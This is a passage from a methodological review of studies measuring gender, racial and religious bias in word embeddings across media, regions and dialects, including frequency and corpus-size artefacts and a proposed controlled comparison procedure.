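Dialects are mainly spoken, so transcribed conversation is in one respect closer to dialect than tweets are. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, trained word vectors on more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television, for both children and adults. Stereotypes such as those linking men with work and women with home appeared consistently across these sources.

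A conference poster from the same research group, *Assessing the Prevalence and Strength of Gender Associations* (Youn, Wu and colleagues, 2020), compared nine gender associations and found them strongest in books for adults and weakest in parents' speech to children. As in the comparison with tweets, the edited text had the stronger stereotypes. But parents talk to small children about food, toys and bedtime far more than about careers, so the subject matter could explain the difference just as well as the lack of editing.

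### Slurs and polite stereotypes

Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022) expected social media text to be more biased than an encyclopedia. In *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, they compared five ready-made sets of word vectors, including some trained on the roughest text available. The sources were Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter, Urban Dictionary (a website where users define slang), and the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

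They used four measures. Besides WEAT and the Embedding Coherence Test, these were relative norm distance, which compares how far words such as occupations lie from the average vector of each group, and relative negative sentiment bias. For the latter, a program learns to tell positive from negative words by their vectors and then rates the words for different groups. The gender scores are averages over several pairs of lists, including career and family, science and arts, and positive and negative words. The race scores compare white names with African, Hispanic and Asian names, using lists of occupations linked to each group. Each cell has gender first and race second:

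| Vectors | WEAT | Embedding Coherence Test | Relative norm distance | Relative negative sentiment bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.778 / 0.179 | 0.752 / 0.786 | 0.087 / 0.151 | 0.033 / 0.095 |
| Wikipedia | 0.893 / 0.439 | 0.829 / 0.903 | 0.204 / 0.253 | 0.052 / 0.118 |
| Twitter | 0.407 / 0.275 | 0.935 / 0.898 | 0.127 / 0.179 | 0.041 / 0.122 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.346 / 0.093 | 0.652 / 0.726 | 0.051 / 0.196 | 0.031 / 0.132 |
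| 4chan and 8chan | 0.699 / 0.271 | 0.783 / 0.835 | 1.666 / 2.572 | 0.059 / 0.299 |
| More bias | higher | lower | higher | higher |

WEAT ranks Wikipedia as the most biased for both gender and race, with Google News second for gender. Relative norm distance and relative negative sentiment bias both rank 4chan and 8chan as the most biased. The Embedding Coherence Test ranks Urban Dictionary as the most biased, while WEAT ranks it as the least. The table supports Elsafoury and colleagues' conclusion that there is no consistent evidence that social media vectors are more biased.

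Some of the disagreement is probably technical, since the five sets of vectors come from different algorithms. The 4chan and 8chan score for relative norm distance is also suspiciously high, at eight to ten times the next highest. This measure uses ordinary distance instead of the cosine, so doubling the length of every vector doubles the score. Unless a researcher first scales all the vectors to the same length, a high score may only mean that the training program produced longer vectors.

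But the measures also detect different kinds of bias. Tests with career, mathematics and science words detect stereotypes about women's roles, such as the claim that women belong in the kitchen, even when they are expressed without rude words. They largely miss insults that don't mention those roles. The difference is visible in the nearest neighbours of *queer*, which are neutral words such as *LGBTQ* and *gay* in the Google News vectors but include several slurs in the vectors from Twitter, Urban Dictionary and the message boards.

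Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *SOS*, therefore built a separate measure for slurs. They averaged the vectors of 279 swear words and calculated the cosine between this average and the vector of each word in a list of words for groups of people, such as *woman*, *lesbian* and *Mexican*. They then rescaled the results within each set of vectors so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Words for women scored 0.88 in the 4chan and 8chan vectors, 0.68 in the Twitter vectors, 0.44 in the Wikipedia vectors and 0.29 in the Google News vectors. Words for LGBTQ people scored highest in the Wikipedia vectors, at 0.67, compared with 0.62 in the 4chan and 8chan vectors.

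The measure rescales cosines within each set of vectors, so it can show which groups are closest to swear words in one corpus, but not which corpus associates groups with swear words most strongly. Suppose that three group words have cosines of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 with the swear words in one set, and 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 in another. After rescaling, both sets have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the associations are much stronger in the second. The Wikipedia result therefore doesn't mean that Wikipedia is more abusive than 4chan. Comparing women with men within each set is safer. Women scored higher than men in 13 of the 15 sets that Elsafoury and colleagues tested. The gap was 0.23 for Twitter and 0.18 for 4chan and 8chan, but only 0.09 for Wikipedia and 0.08 for Google News.

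Across the 15 sets, the scores for women barely correlated with WEAT's gender scores, and the scores for non-white groups correlated negatively with WEAT's race scores. A corpus can therefore have mild stereotypes about mathematics and still contain a lot of abuse. This matters for dialect, which researchers usually find in unmoderated text. The gender tests in *AraWEAT* cover only mathematics, science and the arts, so they can't show whether the Egyptian vectors link women with insults more than the standard ones do.

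### A slang dictionary

In *TFW, DamnGina, Juvie, and Hotsie-Totsie*, Kulkarni and Wang (2017) trained their own slang vectors on the example sentences in Urban Dictionary. They collected the entries with at least 100 votes, a total of 128,807 words and phrases with 328,170 definitions. Because most of the site's users are young, Kulkarni and Wang thought its stereotypes about jobs might be weaker than usual.

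To test this, they used a measure from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had calculated a gender direction g from pairs such as *she* and *he*. The bias is the average, over a list of occupations, of how strongly each one points along that direction either way:

direct bias = mean of |cos(w, g)|

The result for slang was 0.09, close to the 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for Google News. Kulkarni and Wang conclude that slang and news have comparable gender stereotypes about occupations.

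The two scores are hard to compare directly because the slang vectors have 100 dimensions and the Google News vectors have 300. The measure uses the absolute value of the cosine, so even random vectors score above zero, and they score higher with fewer dimensions. Their expected score is about √(2/(πd)) for d dimensions, which is 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.05 for 300. The slang score is barely above the random level for its vectors, while the news score is well above its own. The slang stereotypes could therefore be weaker than the news ones, though this benchmark is rough because trained vectors aren't random.

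Individual occupations suggest that the slang vectors contain some real stereotypes. *Gangster*, *warrior* and *soldier* are among the most male occupations, and *stylist* and *socialite* are among the most female. *Missionary* is also among the most female, but probably because the word has a sexual meaning in slang.

Kulkarni and Wang found much larger differences in other kinds of prejudice. They took about 5,000 first names that have entries in Urban Dictionary and measured how close each one was to a list of sexual insults and related words. Both male and female names were closer to these words in slang than in news, and female names were closer than male names in both. Sex is the most common subject on Urban Dictionary, and many of its entries for names are jokes about people's sex lives, so this result reflects the site's content more than how people who use slang talk about women.

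For religion, the average cosine between words such as *Muslim* and *Buddhist* and words such as *terrorist* and *evil* was 0.34 in slang and 0.16 in news. But the second list also includes *good* and *suave*, so a higher average doesn't by itself show more prejudice. All words may be closer together in the slang vectors, which could be checked with a set of neutral control words. The order of the religions is more informative, because it comes from within one set of vectors. *Muslim*, *Islam* and *Christian* were the closest to *terrorist*, and *Buddhist* and *Jewish* were among the furthest away.

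### English from different places

Comparing regions within one language comes closer to comparing varieties. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) compares regions using English tweets from 2018. Friedman and colleagues trained separate skip-gram vectors for 99 countries and for 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.), with at most 10 million tweets for each. Some places had far fewer, down to 450,000 for Wyoming and 98,000 for Mauritius.

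For each place, they averaged the vectors of the female words and of the male words, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then measured how far lists of words about themes such as government or danger lie along this direction, and compared the results with official statistics on gender gaps. In US states where words such as *threat* and *scary* are more female, women's pay is further behind men's. This linear relationship accounts for 51% of the variation in the pay gap across states (R² = 0.51). Across countries, government words are more female where women have more political power (R² = 0.28).

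These figures may be somewhat too high. Friedman and colleagues used a fifth of the countries or states to select the best-fitting words from each list, then calculated R² on all the places, including that fifth. They also tried many combinations of themes and statistics. But random lists of words never gave an R² above 0.09, so the stronger relationships are unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of algorithm mattered here too. In a separate comparison, with words selected using all the states, the R² for danger words and the pay gap was 0.61 with skip-gram and 0.30 with GloVe. The main results use skip-gram because it gave the strongest relationships.

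Vectors from the same platform, year and algorithm can have different gender associations depending on where the writers live. Utah has the widest gender gap in pay and Vermont the narrowest, though the two states differ much less in grammar, and what people tweet about in each state could easily affect the vectors. A comparison of Egyptian tweets with standard-language tweets from the whole Arab world would mix such local differences with differences in dialect. Restricting the data to English has a similar effect across countries. In a country where few people speak English at home, those who tweet in it may be unusually educated or may be writing for foreigners.

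Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, used English web pages instead of tweets and made the corpora equal in size. They took 282,000 text samples from each of five world regions, assigned pages to countries by web domain (*.in* for India, for example), and trained word2vec on each region separately. They give these WEAT effect sizes without significance tests:

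| Test | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.43 | 1.19 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| Science and arts | 1.25 | 0.33 | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

The difference of 1.9 between Africa and Europe for science is more than twice what chance would usually produce, but it is the largest of ten possible differences between regions. The career and family test gave high scores in every region, and its results were nearly the same with three algorithms on Wikipedia and in the skip-gram vectors from news and Twitter. It is therefore a better starting point for a dialect study than the science and arts test, where the score can change sign for reasons unrelated to dialect.

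A standard test can also miss stereotypes held in a particular region. Borah and colleagues searched the web pages for topics that go with male or female words, and found that fashion went with female words in Europe and North America but with male words in Africa. They then timed six people in each of four regions as they sorted faces and topics, as in the Implicit Association Test. In Europe, pairing fashion with women and Christian theology with men had a stronger effect than pairing family with women and career with men. Six people are too few to establish this, but asking dialect speakers which stereotypes they recognise would add little expense to any new study.

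Comparisons between whole languages show a different geographic pattern. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applies WEAT to ready-made fastText vectors from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from web pages in 75, and finds the pattern described in its title. In the English web pages studied by Borah and colleagues, Africa has the highest scores for mathematics and science, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link to economic development. The cross-language scores also depend on translated word lists and, in many languages, on grammatical gender. Neither study supports using a low score as a sign that a society treats women more equally.

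### Which designs isolate the text

None of these studies isolates dialect. They also differ in how well they separate the effect of the text from the effect of the training:

| Study | Texts compared | Algorithm | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Consistently Biased?* | Wikipedia, web crawl, tweets | GloVe for all | Not given in the main text |
| Chaloner and Maldonado | News, tweets, biomedical articles | Skip-gram for all, but settings may differ | Different |
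| Elsafoury and colleagues | News, Wikipedia, tweets, slang dictionary, message boards | Different | Very different |
| Kulkarni and Wang | Slang dictionary, news | Skip-gram for both, but different vector lengths | Very different |
| Friedman and colleagues | English tweets by country and US state | Skip-gram for all in the main results | Up to 10 million tweets each |
| Borah and colleagues | English web pages by world region | Word2vec for all | Equal numbers of samples |

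Elsafoury and colleagues chose ready-made vectors because other people build software with them. Their results can help a developer choose which vectors to download, but they can't show whether news or message boards contain stronger stereotypes. The best evidence on edited and unedited text is the GloVe comparison by Lauscher and Glavaš, which uses a single set of vectors for each source.

That comparison makes it harder to attribute the higher Egyptian score for mathematics in *AraWEAT* to the medium. If informal text lowers the score in Arabic as it does in English, a more conversational Egyptian corpus should have scored below the standard one. Either something else in the Egyptian text, possibly the dialect, raised the score, or the difference is due to chance, which is the simpler explanation.

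Within English, comparing the matched sets of African American and white tweets from Blodgett and colleagues would avoid the change of medium. The African American set has 830,000 tweets, more than Friedman and colleagues had for Wyoming, so training vectors on it is feasible. But Friedman and colleagues look for patterns across dozens of sets of vectors, where noise in any one set matters little. A comparison of two varieties uses only two sets, and noise in either can produce a false difference.

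## Ruling out false differences: frequency, corpus size and spelling

Two corpora can produce different bias scores even if their writers describe men and women in the same way, because the scores also depend on how often the tested words occur, how much text there is and how consistently people spell. Dialect corpora tend to differ from standard ones in all three.

### Bias scores from shuffled text

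Vectors trained on words in random order still produce bias scores, even though such text can't contain stereotypes. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) made five shuffled versions of the English Wikipedia, which has roughly 1.7 billion words. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context. They then trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the shuffled versions. They measured a word's bias as its average cosine similarity with eight female words minus its average with eight male words.

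The more common a word was, the more male it appeared, although the average bias should be close to zero for common and rare words alike. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, the male bias was large compared with the variation between words. Rare words leaned female in the GloVe vectors and slightly male in the skip-gram vectors.

The likely cause is that the gender words differ in frequency. In this corpus, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million, while *his* occurs 9.6 million times and *her* 3.7 million. Word vectors partly reflect how common a word is, so very common words end up near one another. Because the two most common gender words are male, other common words end up closer to the male list.

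Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by changing the frequency of a single word. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word occurred only 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, which barely changed the frequency of *she*. Because the deletions were random, the remaining uses of *he* had the same kinds of contexts as before. They then compared how close about 4,400 words were to *she* and to *he*.

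With GloVe, making *he* rare moved common words towards *she* and rare words towards *he*. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. With fastText, all the words moved towards *she*, and with skip-gram only the most common ones did. The results were similar for the pairs *African*/*European* and *rich*/*poor*. Valentini and colleagues tried 78 combinations of algorithm and settings on shuffled text, and in every one the similarity between words depended on how frequent they were.

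WEAT is less vulnerable than these single-word scores because it compares two target lists, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. A false effect can arise only if the male and female words differ in frequency and the two target lists do too. Suppose that *he* is three times as common as *she* in a newspaper corpus but equally common in a forum corpus, and that *art* and *dance* are more common than *algebra* and *calculus* in both. GloVe will then move the arts words closer to the male words in the newspaper vectors but not in the forum vectors. This shift counteracts the usual stereotype in the newspaper vectors, so the forum posts will look more sexist even if the words have the same contexts in both corpora.

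This could have affected the comparison of Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic in *AraWEAT*, which doesn't report how often the tested words occur in either corpus. Ready-made vectors rarely come with word counts, but their files usually list the words from most to least common. Valentini and colleagues used these ranks in place of counts for the GloVe and Google News vectors, and the same check would be quick for the Arabic vectors. Both Arabic sets are fastText vectors, so much of any shift may cancel out. That isn't certain, because fastText behaved differently when Valentini and colleagues made *she* rare instead of *he*, for reasons they couldn't explain.

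### Names and racial prejudice on Twitter

A frequency artefact can look convincing when it agrees with outside evidence. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much more closely European American names were associated with pleasant words than African American names were, and compared this score with the area's average result on the Implicit Association Test for race.

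The two measures had a correlation of 0.23. The link was almost as strong (0.22) after van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, education, population, rural housing and region. But it fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant when they controlled instead for the share of names in an area's tweets that were African American, so the correlation is weaker evidence that WEAT detects real prejudice than it first appears.

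Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, so pleasant words tend to be common and unpleasant words rare. Since vectors partly group words by frequency, rare names end up near unpleasant words. In areas with few Black residents, people on Twitter seldom mention African American names, so WEAT scores for prejudice are high there. A warning sign was that some of the other measures of prejudice correlated with WEAT in the wrong direction. For example, areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys tended to have lower WEAT scores (a correlation of −0.19). That correlation was also no longer significant after controlling for name frequency.

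Van Loon and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the original result a complete artefact. With 214 areas, the estimate of 0.06 has a standard error of at least 0.07, so a weak real link remains possible. How often people mention African American names may also partly reflect segregation or prejudice, so controlling for name frequency could remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure. Still, the WEAT scores add little to what a simple count of names would show.

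The result matters for anyone comparing text by Black and white writers, such as the two sets of tweets that Blodgett and colleagues collected. Black writers probably mention people called Jamal more often than white writers do, and people called Brad less often. Even if both groups wrote equally warmly about everyone, African American names would be rarer in the white writers' tweets and therefore closer to the unpleasant words, which would make the white writers look more prejudiced. Many researchers would expect that result, so they might not look for another explanation. The comparison is only informative if the names have similar frequencies in both corpora. The same applies to any test in which names represent a group, such as a comparison of Christian and Muslim names in Egyptian text.

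Leaving out rare names can create a different problem. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, measured how close Asian surnames were to words such as *devious* and *bizarre* in twentieth-century American texts. The most common surnames gave a higher bias score than the full list, but they were often the names of historical figures such as Mao, who don't represent Asian people in general.

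### Too little text

*AraWEAT* includes an experiment that shows how much the size of a corpus can matter. Lauscher and colleagues trained CBOW vectors on samples of 300,000 and one million sentences of Arabic news from the same years. The smaller samples showed no significant association between mathematics and men in any of the eight years tested. The larger samples did in 2009, 2015 and 2017. Here are the effect sizes for the six years in which both can be compared, with a dagger for those that aren't significant:

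| Year | 300,000 sentences | One million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.52† | 0.92 |
| 2010 | −0.45† | 0.32† |
| 2011 | 0.06† | 0.50† |
| 2015 | −0.02† | 0.97 |
| 2016 | 0.30† | 0.72† |
| 2017 | 0.16† | 0.95 |

The score is higher for the larger sample in every year, by 0.81 on average. That is about the same as the largest difference between Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic in the study (0.80), although the larger and smaller samples have the same variety, type of text and algorithm. The larger samples also gave better vectors. Their similarity scores for pairs of sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.37 to 0.43 in these years, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 for the smaller samples.

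*AraWEAT* concludes that larger corpora lead to more prominent biases, but this fits only some of its results. Vectors trained on the news from all years together scored 0.56 for mathematics, which isn't significant and is lower than the scores for four of the single years. Yet these vectors did best on the sentence test, at 0.52. A plausible explanation is that more text reduces noise until the score settles at the level of bias in the corpus, whether high or low.

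If news sentences average 20 to 25 words, 300,000 of them contain about six to eight million words, roughly as many as the African American tweets of Blogett and colleagues. A low score from those tweets would therefore be weak evidence of mild stereotypes. But corpus size is unlikely to explain the higher Egyptian scores in *AraWEAT*, because the Egyptian corpus was almost certainly smaller.

GloVe-V, a method developed by Vallebueno and colleagues, estimates how uncertain each vector is because of limited text. If all the other vectors stay fixed, a word's GloVe vector is the solution to a regression with one data point for each different word that occurs near it. The regression gives standard errors, which are large for rare words because they have few data points. A researcher can then draw many slightly different versions of the vectors from within this uncertainty and calculate the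 effect size for each version.

In the American texts, the effect size for career and family was significantly larger than the one for mathematics and the arts (p < 0.001), but not the one for science and the arts (p = 0.11). The method works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than their vectors have dimensions. In a relatively small corpus of *New York Times* articles, 36% of the words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional ones. A study of a small dialect corpus would therefore need vectors with few dimensions.

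### Several spellings of one word

Chaloner and Maldonado suspect that their Twitter scores were lower because unusual spellings "divide up the semantic signal" of words. One of their examples is *alwaaaaays*, which no standard word list includes. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

Splitting a word into several spellings lowers the effect size if it adds noise, which is likely because each spelling occurs less often than all the spellings combined. If splitting only weakens every association by the same factor, the effect size doesn't change.

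For example, suppose that the mathematics words score 0.10 higher than the arts words on average. Within each list, real differences between the words have a standard deviation of 0.04, and noise adds another 0.04. The effect size is then about

0.10 / √(0.04² + 0.04² + 0.05²) = 1.32

where 0.05 is half the gap between the lists. Now suppose that people spell every word in four equally common ways and the test includes only one of them. Each tested spelling has a quarter of the word's occurrences. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of occurrences, its standard deviation doubles to 0.08 and the effect size falls to about 0.98.

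This calculation assumes that people choose spellings at random, which often isn't true. *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments* (2026) found that the vectors of words with the same unusual spelling pattern, such as *dèi*, *wèi* and *mèi*, clustered together, and suggests that these spellings have social meaning. *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?* (Nguyen and Grieve, 2020) found that even vectors from skip-gram, which treats words as indivisible units, partly reflect patterns of spelling variation. If people who write more formally prefer the standard spelling, a test with only that spelling measures their stereotypes and misses everyone else's, so the score could be too high or too low.

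Splitting words unevenly across spellings can also create a frequency artefact. If a dialect has one common spelling for *he* but four for *she*, the tested spelling of *she* will be rarer than *he*, even if people write about men and women equally often.

FastText reduces the spelling problem because similar spellings share letter sequences, so what the program learns from one also affects the others. *Evaluating Informal-Domain Word Representations With UrbanDictionary* (2016) suggests, after experiments with GloVe, that models using letters should handle online spelling variants much better. But fastText can't connect spellings that have no letters in common, such as an Egyptian word written in both Arabic and Latin script. Shared letter sequences also make some male and female words more alike, which weakens the contrast between the male and female lists. For example, *male* is part of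 *female*, and the Arabic for "daughter" is the word for "son" with an extra letter.

Another approach is to train the model on pairs of misspelled and correct words. In *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) extended fastText this way, so that each misspelling gets a vector close to that of the correct word. But if the pairs treated dialect words as misspellings of standard ones, the training would remove some of the differences that the researcher wants to measure.

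To measure the effect of splitting alone, a researcher could randomly replace words in the standard corpus with invented spellings until each word has as many variants as a typical dialect word, then train new vectors. The contexts would be the same, so any consistent change in the score would come from the spelling.

### Counting neighbours directly

A simpler measure of bias avoids vectors altogether and counts how often a word appears near male and female words. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, base it on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. For a word x, the bias simplifies to

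bias(x) = log(P(x | female words) / P(x | male words))

where P(x | female words) is the probability that a word found near the female words is x. In the English Wikipedia, *nurse* has a bias of 1.32, and e^1.32 is about 3.7, so *nurse* is 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. Counting only the phrases "male nurse" and "female nurse" could give the opposite result, but the lists also include the much more common pronouns.

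The measure has an approximate standard error of

√(1/f + 1/m)

where f and m are the number of times x appears near female and male words. Suppose that the female and male words are equally common in a small dialect corpus and that *algebra* appears near them 8 and 12 times. It is then 1.5 times as likely to appear near a male word, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.7, so the direction of the bias is unknown. With 800 and 1,200 occurrences, the interval would be 1.4 to 1.6.

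In a test on occupations, this measure correlated with the share of women in each job about as well as vectors did (0.69, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe). When Valentini and colleagues applied it to shuffled text, they found a slight male tilt for all words but no clear relationship between bias and frequency.

The counts ignore indirect evidence. Vectors can link *algebra* to men through words such as *engineer*, even if *algebra* seldom appears near *he*. The counts also miss synonyms and other spellings unless the researcher lists them. The standard error treats each occurrence as independent, so the interval will be too narrow for text that repeats the same sentences, such as the template articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia.

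### A controlled comparison

*Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (Dunn, 2023) is the closest existing precedent for a controlled comparison. It compares English from North America, Europe, Africa and South Asia, using a billion-word corpus for each region, half from web pages and half from tweets. Dunn trained fastText vectors on each corpus five times, reordering the text each time but keeping the settings the same, and compared the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 16,812 words.

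Two sets of vectors trained on the same corpus shared 72% to 74% of these neighbours on average, but sets from different regions shared only 20% to 27%. The regional differences are much larger than those caused by randomness in training. Not all of them come from dialect, because people in different regions also write about different things. The 72% to 74% figure also comes from training on exactly the same text, and vectors trained on two separate billion-word samples of North American English would probably share fewer neighbours. Dunn also didn't measure stereotypes, and a word can get many new neighbours without becoming more male or female. Words such as *mother* and *grandmother* were quite stable across regions, which is encouraging for tests that rely on them.

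The following procedure adds controls to stereotype tests. It combines methods from different studies and is not an established standard. No study covered here has used all of it.

1. Collect four corpora, with edited and user-generated text in both varieties on similar subjects and from similar dates, and compare standard with dialect only within the same medium. Suppose that newspapers score 1.2, standard-language forum posts 0.7 and dialect forum posts 0.6. Comparing the newspapers with the dialect posts gives a difference of 0.6, but 0.5 of it comes from the medium. If there isn't enough edited dialect text, the two forum corpora still allow the most useful comparison.

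2. Remove duplicates, then drop random documents from the larger corpora until all four have the same number of words. Equal numbers of documents aren't enough, because a tweet is much shorter than an article.

3. Use the same algorithm, window, vector length, minimum word count and number of passes through the text for every corpus. Repeat the comparison with a second algorithm, since word frequency affects GloVe, skip-gram and fastText differently.

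4. Train on two versions of each corpus, one with the original spelling and one with unified spelling. If the difference between standard and dialect disappears in the second version, either splitting caused it or the unified spelling has merged groups of writers with different views. Testing each common spelling separately in the original version can help to tell which.

5. Count the test words in every corpus and choose male and female words with similar frequencies. In the English Wikipedia, *boy*, *male* and *brother* have nearly the same counts as *girl*, *sister* and *daughter*, while *he* and *she* are far apart. Leaving out the pronouns discards a lot of data, so it makes sense to report results with and without them. Valentini and colleagues also suggest duplicating documents at random to balance the counts, but warn that this is difficult with many words at once.

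6. Train new vectors on resampled documents. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) describes drawing 20 samples with replacement, each as large as the original corpus. The second-lowest and second-highest results then give a 90% confidence interval. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) warns that sampling with replacement doesn't allow reliable comparisons of stability between corpora of different sizes, which is another reason to equalise them first.

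7. Shuffle the words of each corpus several times, train on the results and calculate the same scores. These show what frequency alone produces, so they are a better zero point than the number zero. Compare the raw difference between the mathematics and arts scores as well as the effect size, because in shuffled text a tiny difference divided by a tiny standard deviation can give a large effect size.

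8. Calculate the PMI measure for the same words. If it agrees with the vectors, a frequency artefact is less likely. If it doesn't, the cause may be frequency, indirect associations or too few occurrences, and the confidence intervals will show whether the counts are large enough to tell.

9. Test the difference between the corpora directly, word by word, instead of comparing two p-values. Choose the main analysis in advance. Two algorithms, two versions of the spelling and three word lists already give twelve results, and one of them could easily be significant by chance.

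Document resampling and GloVe-V measure different kinds of uncertainty. Vallebueno and colleagues point out that a common word concentrated in a few documents gives unstable results when resampling omits those documents, even if its vector fits the full corpus well. A rare word used the same way in many documents can look stable under resampling although its vector is based on little data. Dialect corpora often contain both kinds of word, because a few very active forum members can write a large share of the posts.

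### When the dialect corpus is too small

Cutting every corpus to the size of the smallest can leave too little text for useful vectors. Van Loon and colleagues had this problem because half of their metropolitan areas had fewer than about 615,000 tweets. They used a method from an earlier study of social distancing, *Explaining the Trump Gap in Social Distancing Using COVID Discourse* (Van Loon, Stewart and colleagues).

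Van Loon and colleagues first trained a base model on one million tweets, drawn in equal numbers from each area. For each area, they then continued training a copy of this model on 500,000 local tweets. The copies started with the same vectors, which local usage then moved in different directions. They repeated the whole process five times and averaged the WEAT scores.

In a dialect study, the researcher would train a base model on equal amounts of standard and dialect text, then update one copy with standard text and another with an equal amount of dialect text. The 830,000 African American tweets of Blodgett and colleagues would be enough for an update of the size van Loon and colleagues used. A word such as *algebra* would start with a reasonable vector even if it hardly occurs in the dialect sample.

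But a rare word also changes little during the update, so its vector mostly reflects the mixed base corpus. The method therefore tends to make the two varieties look more alike than they are, and finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't remove frequency artefacts either, since van Loon and colleagues found such artefacts in vectors trained this way.

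## Whether the differences reach the tools that dialect speakers use

A stereotype in word vectors harms dialect speakers only if a program that uses the vectors treats them worse because of it. Many developers don't train their own vectors. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which vectors trained on a large corpus such as Wikipedia become the first layer of a program that has little training text. The developer then supplies labelled examples, such as comments marked as abusive or harmless, and the program learns to classify comments from the vectors of their words. Unequal treatment can come from the vectors, the labels or the choice of examples, and better vectors only help with the first.

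### Stating the harm

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) begin *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* by quoting a complaint that work on bias is "rife with unstated assumptions". Su Lin Blodgett and three co-authors made that complaint in a 2020 survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings. They argue that calling a system biased means little until researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

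An association between mathematics and men in the Egyptian vectors does not by itself show harm to anyone. It would be harmful if, for example, a job site showed fewer engineering vacancies to women who write their profiles in Egyptian Arabic, and someone could check whether that happens.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, write that a biased hate-speech detector unfairly censors posts in African American English and makes its speakers less visible on social media. They call the harm that scores such as WEAT capture "unclear", so they test whether the scores predict anything harmful.

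### A German classifier that inherited prejudice

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in word embeddings*, studied how stereotypes in text carry over into a classifier. They trained GloVe vectors on the German Wikipedia and, separately, on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main political parties. To measure gender bias, they compared how close the masculine and feminine forms of each job title were to *man* and to *woman*. They made similar comparisons for Germans and foreigners and for gay and straight people.

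The vectors linked women with nursing and secretarial work, and men with policing and command. Words for Germans lay near *charm* and *passion*, while words for foreigners lay near immigration, law and crime. Stereotypes were stronger in Wikipedia, while social media contained more intense prejudice against groups. In English, Wikipedia likewise scores high on tests of gender roles, and message boards score high on tests of slurs.

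Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word is positive or negative, and tested it on first names typical of nine groups, including Germans, Turks, Poles and Arabs. A name is neither positive nor negative, so an unbiased classifier should give it a neutral score. This classifier rated German names as positive and foreign names as negative. It also reproduced the vectors' difference between men and women unchanged.

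This result was almost inevitable because the classifier's input was a single word. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the word's vector by a weight and adds up the results. The weights that separate *wonderful* from *terrible* also separate names near *wonderful* from names near *terrible*. A program that processes whole comments has more information to use, so this experiment shows that a classifier can inherit prejudice from vectors, but not how much a typical product inherits.

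Word frequency may explain part of the result. Turkish and Arabic names are presumably rarer than German ones in German text, and van Loon and colleagues found that rare names tend to end up near unpleasant words. If frequency does contribute, the scores are weaker evidence of what Germans think about foreigners. But a product that used the embeddings would still give a customer called Mehmet the lower score, which can do him real harm.

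### Why bias scores often fail to predict unfair systems

Researchers who lowered the WEAT scores of embeddings had generally assumed that this would also make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it with hundreds of trained models. In each experiment, they trained vectors, calculated WEAT, built a system on the vectors and measured how unequally it treated two groups. Then they made the vectors more or less biased, repeated both measurements and calculated the correlation between the two.

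They changed the bias in two ways. First, they edited the corpus before training. Deleting some sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and deleting sentences with *he* in the same role strengthens it. Second, they trained on the unedited corpus and then used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to move the vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart.

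The systems performed two tasks, coreference resolution (working out which person a pronoun refers to) and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", *she* is the farmer, and a biased system gets this wrong more often than when the pronoun is *he*. For hate speech, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech) and recall (the share of hate speech that the system flags) for different targets. They trained the vectors on text that matched each task, using 440 million words of Wikipedia for coreference, and 38 million words of English tweets and 143 million of Spanish ones for hate speech.

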